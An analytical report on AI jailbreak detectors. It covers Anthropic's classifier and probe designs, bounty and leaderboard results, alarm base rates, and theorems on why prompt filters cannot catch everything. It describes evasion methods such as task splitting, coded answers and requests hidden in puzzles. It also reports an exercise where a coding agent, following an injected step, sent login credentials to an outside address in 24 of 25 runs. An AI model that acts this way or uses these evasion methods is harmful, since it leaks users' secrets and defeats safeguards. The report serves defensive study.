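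They tested the change with another bounty, this time with eight questions. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate classifiers, but it cost 50% more to run because a larger model now processed every response.

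Two further changes reduced the compute required. The first was a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The lightweight classifier can raise many false alarms because users see them only if the second classifier also flags the exchange.

The second change replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a small calculation on the activations that the protected model produces anyway. For the activations *a* at a given token, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

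> *p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A probe that judges a response token by token must be trained with care because the label applies to the whole exchange. An exchange that ends in weapons instructions may begin with harmless chemistry, and a simple training method would teach the probe to flag harmless chemistry too. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it.

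When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two raw scores:

> *z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a threshold of 0, a strongly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a mildly positive probe score and prevent a flag. The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

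| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

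The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic. Its refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, while the classifiers scored real exchanges without blocking them. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's rate of 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which represents about 19 conversations. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that the researchers measured for separate classifiers on production traffic.

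The robustness result is promising but rests on very few events. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. At the separate classifiers' rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to yield about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, a system no better than the separate classifiers would still yield one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded model, some of the questions and the payments also changed between rounds, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much each change helped.

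A bounty can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, that result depends on who looked and for how long. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that the bounty's participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated search has since evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

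### How many alarms are real

A detector used at scale may need a refusal rate as low as 0.05%, because a higher rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a detector screens 1 million prompts, 0.1% of which are attacks. If it catches 90% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless prompts, it raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

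If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

> share of alarms that are real = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise that share to 64%, with about 500 false alarms instead of 9,990. But attempts to get help with chemical weapons are presumably much rarer than one prompt in a thousand. If there were only 10 in a million, the detector would raise about 9 true alarms and 500 false ones even at the lower false positive rate.

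A company can't solve this by having people review every alarm. *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 Anthropic engineering post, describes a related problem with the company's coding agent, which used to ask permission before many actions. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. A reviewer who finds that 92 of every 100 alarms are false would probably start paying less attention too.

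Counting alarms by account is more informative. If a harmless user sends 20 prompts and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more alarms is about 1 in 1,000. An attacker who keeps rewording a forbidden request will often reach three alarms quickly. However, false alarms aren't independent, because a chemistry student or a security engineer may ask similar questions all day. An automatic ban after three alarms would mainly affect such people.

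### How often repeated attempts succeed

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. A detector that stops 99% of attacks therefore offers little protection against someone who can keep trying without penalty.

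Anthropic has published figures that can be compared with the formula, though they measure prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In a test of agents by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The formula gives 9.5% for 100 attempts. Rounding could explain the difference, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%.

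Variation between targets could also explain it. Suppose that 1 scenario in 20 is vulnerable, with a 2% success rate per attempt, and the rest are secure. The average success rate is 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 4.3% of scenarios. More attempts would help only in the vulnerable scenarios.

Attempts can also depend on one another in other ways. Resending an identical prompt usually gains nothing against a detector, and a slightly changed version will probably fail for the same reason, so the formula overstates the risk. It understates the risk when the attacker learns from refusals. After one success, the attacker can reuse the method, and the chance of success on the next attempt may be close to 100%. The company can also change the odds by closing the account or retraining the detector.

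The same assumption can make a defence look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues estimate how much the contest's classifiers would hinder a project with 50 steps that must all succeed. Based on their best participant, they give the attacker a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. A full answer leads to success 95% of the time and a partial answer 50%, so each step succeeds 77% of the time, compared with 95% with an unguarded model. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of finishing falls from 7.7% to about 0.0002%.

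The researchers present this only as an illustration and consider their estimate of the attacker's success generous. Even so, the size of the drop depends heavily on assuming that the steps succeed or fail independently. A jailbreak that works on one step will often work on the next, and an attacker can retry after a failure.

### Evidence from deployed models

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) discusses a disputed report of a bypass in Claude Fable 5, a system already in use. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

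Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The US government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The 99% figure applies only to that one known technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix was worth the extra false positives.

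Anthropic made each false alarm less disruptive. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the application notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A programmer whose harmless question sets off the classifiers still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

Some attacks contain almost nothing for a classifier to detect. Anthropic's engineering post describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in the company's coding agent. Most of it read like ordinary setup instructions, but one step told the agent to send login credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic classes this as prompt injection and points out that the instructions didn't look out of place because the user had supplied them. Blocking outgoing network traffic would have stopped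 the theft regardless of the prompt's wording. Anthropic concludes that protection based on models and classifiers will never be 100% effective.

Company reports like these contain information that nobody else has, especially the refusal rate on real traffic, but they are hard to compare. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that AI companies have mostly described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a new model with their previous one.

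FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four companies' models in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each model, all built from publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, a looser standard than Anthropic's.

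| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

These large differences under the same conditions show that a company can stop this set of familiar attacks. The results combine the effects of detectors and the models' own refusals. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because attackers can also invent new methods. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with no failures in FAR.AI's test, to help with cyberattacks. The article argues that outside researchers need better channels for reporting what they find.

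On Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 attacks designed with expert help produced 385. An automated test without expert help could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A pass-through rate counts every missed attack equally, whether it produces a rude joke or a working cyberattack. The bounties dealt with this by focusing on universal jailbreaks, which left no good way to describe jailbreaks that weren't universal. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a scale for jailbreaks that defeat a model's cybersecurity safeguards.

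Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes a scale that gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Two scores measure severity, based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other tools can already do and how many kinds of task it works on. The other two measure likelihood, based on how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to find. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the score for capability gain limits what that rating can be.

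The first score depends on what attackers can already get without the jailbreak. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero, because criminals already sell that service. The rating can therefore fall over time even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic, which published a draft of a similar scale in July 2026, gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same result would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

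If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that bypass would also score low, because weaker models could do the same work. But the US government had considered it serious enough to restrict access to the model. An agreed scale might have given the two sides a common basis for discussion, but someone would still have had to choose the other models and tools for comparison, and a company rating its own product has an interest in that choice.

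The scale is a proposal, open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime. It covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to the weapons questions in Anthropic's bounties. Because it rates jailbreaks that people have already found, a developer could use it to decide which ones to fix first, but not to estimate how many attacks a detector will miss.

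### What a small developer can expect

A small developer who installs a detector from a guardrail framework shouldn't expect results like Anthropic's. Anthropic's classifiers guard against a few narrow subjects, while most developers want to stop jailbreaks in general. Anthropic built the classifiers from its own language models and trained them on large amounts of generated data. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data improved robustness. Anthropic can also pay hundreds of people to attack each version, watch accounts for repeated alarms, and retrain the classifiers when an attack succeeds.

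Developers who reach a model through a provider's service usually can't see its activations, so they can't add a probe. They may not need one for the most dangerous subjects, because any classifiers the provider runs also protect their applications. But those classifiers enforce the provider's rules, so they won't stop a user from persuading a travel assistant to write insults or break another rule that matters only to that business.

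Developers who run an open model can read its activations and could train a probe, but they don't get a provider's safeguards. In December 2026 Gray Swan published a comparison of AI models in which open models were generally easier to manipulate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for the best of Google's models. Prompt injection is a different threat from jailbreaking, but Gray Swan also found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

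Parts of the design would work in a small application. A developer can write down what to allow as well as what to block, use a lightweight check to decide which prompts need a slower one, and give the second check both the prompt and the response. Sending flagged requests to a more limited model, as Anthropic does, would make false alarms less disruptive.

The developer can also run the detector on real traffic for a few weeks without blocking anything. About 6,000 harmless prompts with no alarms would make the developer reasonably confident that the false positive rate is no higher than 0.05%, and even a modest chatbot may receive that many in that time. Measuring the share of attacks caught is much harder, because ordinary traffic contains few attacks and the developer has no reliable way to count the ones the detector missed.

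## What mathematical results say about prompt filters

Testing cannot prove that a detector has no weaknesses, so several researchers have tried to prove that no detector can stop every jailbreak. Their results rest on very different assumptions, and some of the conclusions people have drawn from them are stronger than the proofs support.

### Gödel's theorem and finite sets of guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) makes the broadest claim, that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that defeats it. Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published the final version in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026.

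The proof adapts a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement if it is strong enough for arithmetic and never proves anything false. Vassilev uses a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a million random digits almost certainly require a program nearly as long as the digits themselves.

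The argument has five steps:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one text. For infinitely many forbidden prompts *x*, it is therefore true that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this for one such prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found that proof, and output *x*.
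4. The search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed number for everything else. For large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts what the checker proved.
5. Some truth about forbidden prompts is therefore unprovable, and Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts evade any policy.

If *n* is 1,000,000, storing it takes 20 bits. If the rest of the search program took 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits would output a text that supposedly needs a program of more than 1,000,000 bits.

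The conclusion about evasion in step 5 doesn't follow. The checker can't prove a statement about how far a prompt can be compressed, but a filter doesn't need to prove it. Suppose a user asks for bomb-making instructions in the first line and then adds a million random characters. It may be impossible to prove that no short program produces the whole text, but a filter can still block the prompt because of the request.

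The definitions are also a problem. Vassilev defines forbidden prompts as those that are unacceptable under the policy and blocked by it, so the prompts in the proof are already blocked. The search in step 3 also needs a program that can identify forbidden prompts, and a filter could use the same program to block them. The theorem doesn't require the filter to accept any prompts either. A filter that blocks every prompt is finite and lets no forbidden prompt through, so a correct version of the claim would have to require the filter to accept useful prompts.

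*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) restates the argument with clearer premises but leaves a similar gap. Hasan proves that, for large *n*, a formal system that never proves falsehoods can't prove both that a text complies with a policy and that no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs it. Hasan then concludes that no such system can certify every compliant text. But the difficulty may come entirely from the claim about program length. If a policy allows any text with an even number of bits, for example, the combined statement is still unprovable for large *n*, but anyone can certify compliance by counting the bits.

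### Whether the argument fits classifiers

Vassilev applies the theorem to AI systems of every design, arguing that they all rely on computation. A classifier is a finite program, but it returns a score and is sometimes wrong, whereas Vassilev's checker returns 1 only if a statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. An explicit rule fits the premise better, since one can verify that a text contains a banned phrase, but this proves only that the text matches the rule.

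Gödel's theorem limits systems that never assert anything false, but a detector that tolerates some false positives can block a prompt without proof that it is harmful. A developer could block every prompt that the detector can't clear. The developer would then refuse some harmless prompts, but wouldn't let an attack through just because nobody could classify it.

Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, but it would be too large to be practical. There are about 10¹⁴³¹ prompts of exactly 1,000 characters that use only lower-case letters and spaces. In one of the two cases in this proof, the statement about program length is false, so a checker that fails to prove it has not missed a true statement.

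The practical claim is probably still right. Vassilev points out that a request to show how people break the encryption used by banks could be about history, academic cryptography or an actual attack, and that the context may not make clear which. Attackers have endless ways to create such ambiguity. This informal argument and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues support the claim better than the theorem does. But in June 2026 NIST announced the theorem as proof that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules, and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated this without questioning the step from unprovable statements to successful jailbreaks.

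### Filters that compute less than the model

A stronger argument comes from cryptography. An input filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, because it has to check every prompt quickly and with little compute. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference in size.

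They use time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996 as a way of sending messages to the future. The sender can seal a message quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computation to open it and can't save time by using more machines. The proof has three main premises:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its developers may have tested prompts on the model, but the filter can't see the model's internal workings.
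- Harmless users send many different prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. A later version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both are common assumptions in cryptography, but nobody has proved them.

Suppose opening a puzzle takes a billion steps, and the filter can run a million steps on each prompt while the model can run ten billion. An attacker seals a harmful request in the puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The filter can't tell the puzzle from random noise, so it can't block such prompts without blocking harmless ones at almost the same rate. The model has time to open the puzzle and carry out the request.

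The researchers prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model for which this works against every filter that runs much faster than the model. They construct that model themselves and give it a special mode for finding and opening the puzzles, which they acknowledge may seem contrived. They argue that an outside body imposing a filter, such as a regulator, would need it to work with any model, so one exception is enough to rule out a universal filter.

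That defence is sound for a regulator who can't inspect the models. A developer who wants to protect one particular chatbot has a different problem, because the theorem doesn't show that this chatbot would solve such a puzzle. It shows only that no filter much weaker than the model it protects is safe for every possible model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates this by concluding that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. Still, real models can often interpret text that their filters can't, so the weakness that the proof exploits does exist in practice.

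Ball and colleagues also tested two guard models on 1,097 ordinary jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them and ShieldGemma let through 79%. These results don't establish that a shortage of computation caused the misses. A guard with ample capacity to process a jailbreak can still miss it because its training didn't cover that kind of prompt.

If opening the puzzle takes *t* steps, the usual security guarantee covers filters limited to about *t*^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5, a puzzle of 10¹² steps would be secure against filters limited to about a million steps. A filter with half the model's computing power could fall outside the guarantee. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The theorem rules out filters far weaker than the model, and it doesn't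 prove that an equally powerful filter would work.

Some systems don't meet the proof's premises for other reasons. Anthropic's linear probe reads the protected model's activations, so it isn't an external filter as the proof defines one. SelfGrader uses the protected model as the guard, but only to grade the prompt, which may take much less computation than writing a long answer. An application that offers users a short menu of fixed prompts doesn't meet the second premise, because its harmless prompts aren't varied enough to hide anything in.

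The 2025 version adds two theorems that cover much stronger filters, including ones with more computing power than the model, as long as they can't break the encryption. In these cases the model co-operates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that the attacker uses. This is closer to a model with a deliberate back door than to a user jailbreaking an ordinary chatbot.

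### What the cryptographic results say about outputs

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For every model, there is another with about the same running time whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs.

The theorem depends mostly on its measure of harm, which neither the model nor the filter can consult and which may take far longer to compute than either can run. The researchers give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients, where the harm may become clear only after someone carries out the plan. They say that if harm is easy to recognise in a response, an output filter is trivial to build. The theorem therefore does little to weaken the practical case for output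 checks where the forbidden content is recognisable. It is more relevant where a user can spend longer decoding a response than the filter can.

### Filters that rewrite the prompt

Some defences alter a suspicious prompt and send the new version to the model. Ball and colleagues show that these can fail too, if the hidden message survives the kinds of edit the filter may make. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion without cryptography, in a computer-checked proof.

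One mathematical result shows that no defence can leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every prompt safe all at once if the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. Suppose each prompt has a danger score and only those below 0.5 are safe. The defence must leave prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. If these prompts get closer and closer to one that scores exactly 0.5, a defence that makes no sudden jumps must leave that prompt unchanged too, even though it isn't safe.

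A detector that allows or blocks makes such a jump, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In their introduction, Bhatt and colleagues name input classifiers among the defences they have in mind, but their statement of scope excludes classifiers that reject prompts, as well as output filters and safety training. The theorem also guarantees failure only on a borderline prompt. To prove that clearly unsafe prompts get through, the researchers must also assume that danger rises steeply near the boundary.

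A proof shows that, for a finite set of prompts, a defence that makes every prompt safe and leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A detector that returns the same refusal for every prompt it blocks already does this.

### Programs whose behaviour nobody can predict

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had earlier argued that judging meaning is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can judge every case correctly. Their argument concerns prompts and responses that contain programs. Whether a program is acceptable depends on what it does, and Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter that always judged programs correctly would be such an algorithm, so it can't exist.

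In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that tests even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproved, states that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so certifying it would mean proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle also shows that, for a ban of this kind, someone who watches every program for long enough will catch each violation, but no method can clear every safe program.

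Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited time and memory. With a time limit, a checker can run the program until the limit expires. But Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must do about as much work as running the program for the whole period. The cryptographic result similarly shows that a checker that does much less work than the system it checks can't always be right.

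Adding randomness doesn't remove the limit. Pérez-Acle shows that a randomised classifier with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each program could be turned into one that is always right, which is impossible without a time limit. The theorem doesn't rule out ordinary jailbreak detectors, because they don't guarantee that accuracy on every prompt. A detector may be right on 95% of a test set and still be wrong every time on a particular prompt.

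Undecidability matters most for coding assistants and agents that run code. Most of this report's earlier jailbreak examples are requests in ordinary language, and a filter can refuse a request for malware without predicting what any program will do.

### Coded answers and harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument applies to responses of limited length. They reason that if a response is forbidden, a coded version that the user can decode should be forbidden too. If a filter allows some texts and forbids others, a user and a model could use a code in which an allowed text stands for a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the response, without access to the code, can't rule this out for any text, so it must allow every text or none.

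The premises are demanding, because the model must correctly apply any code the user describes, and the filter must treat a text as forbidden merely because some code might turn it into forbidden content. A filter that followed this standard would be unusable, since it would have to block even a weather forecast. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the result doesn't cover a check that considers inputs and outputs together. Anthropic's exchange classifier is such a check, and the text it examines may include the user's description of the code.

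The third argument is about composition. If *w* is a forbidden text, it may be possible to write it as

> *w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *eₙ*)

where each piece *e* is harmless and *S* is the way the pieces fit together. This is the general form of the attack that splits a forbidden task into ordinary questions. Every verdict on an individual prompt may be correct, because the harm lies in a combination that the filter never sees. Glukhov and colleagues compare this to an idea in Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which several robots each perform an apparently innocent task and together poison someone.

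The attacker has to know *S*, which limits the danger. In the extreme case, the pieces are single letters, and someone who knows how to arrange them already has the forbidden text. The attack is useful only when the pieces contain information the attacker lacks and the attacker can work out how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues say the risk needs assessing case by case. They recommend treating it as a computer security problem because a better prompt classifier wouldn't solve it. Their suggested measures include monitoring users and restricting what untrusted people and documents can cause a system to do.

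### Existence, frequency and cost

Even a sound proof that some prompt defeats a filter doesn't show whether the filter misses half of all attacks or one in a trillion. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that random programs seldom cause the difficulty but an attacker can write one that does. A low average failure rate therefore offers little reassurance if attackers can search for the exceptions.

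The proofs also don't establish how much effort that search would take. For the special model in Ball and colleagues' theorem, an attacker can produce suitable prompts about as quickly as harmless ones, but this isn't an estimate for any commercial model. The theorems have no bearing on the large differences in effort that FAR.AI found between companies' models.

A filter can also be useful without judging every input correctly. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can sometimes use a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The gatekeeper may allow or refuse any other program. Uber's allowlist applies a similar idea to prompts, but without that guarantee.

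Vassilev's advice to defenders also allows for imperfect guardrails. In NIST's account, red teams should keep looking for new adversarial prompts, developers should update the guardrails against the prompts found, and the organisation should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit too expensive for attackers. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one, but defenders still have to make the search expensive.

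Updates could make a jailbreak unprofitable for an attacker. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and earns $50 per use, so the attacker needs 200 uses to break even. If the company notices and blocks it after 100 uses, the attacker loses $5,000. But if it also works 100 times on each of three other companies' systems, the attacker makes a $10,000 profit. NIST warned in its announcement that attackers soon try an exploit on other systems with the same weakness, so companies could make jailbreaks less profitable by sharing reports of new ones.

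The approach works less well when a single success is very valuable, because the attacker may get what they need before anyone updates the filter. Automated search can also reduce the effort needed to find the next jailbreak, and each update may block more harmless prompts, as Anthropic found with its new classifier for Claude Fable 5. A company would therefore have to keep measuring both the effort an attack takes and the burden of its own defences, because both will soon change.
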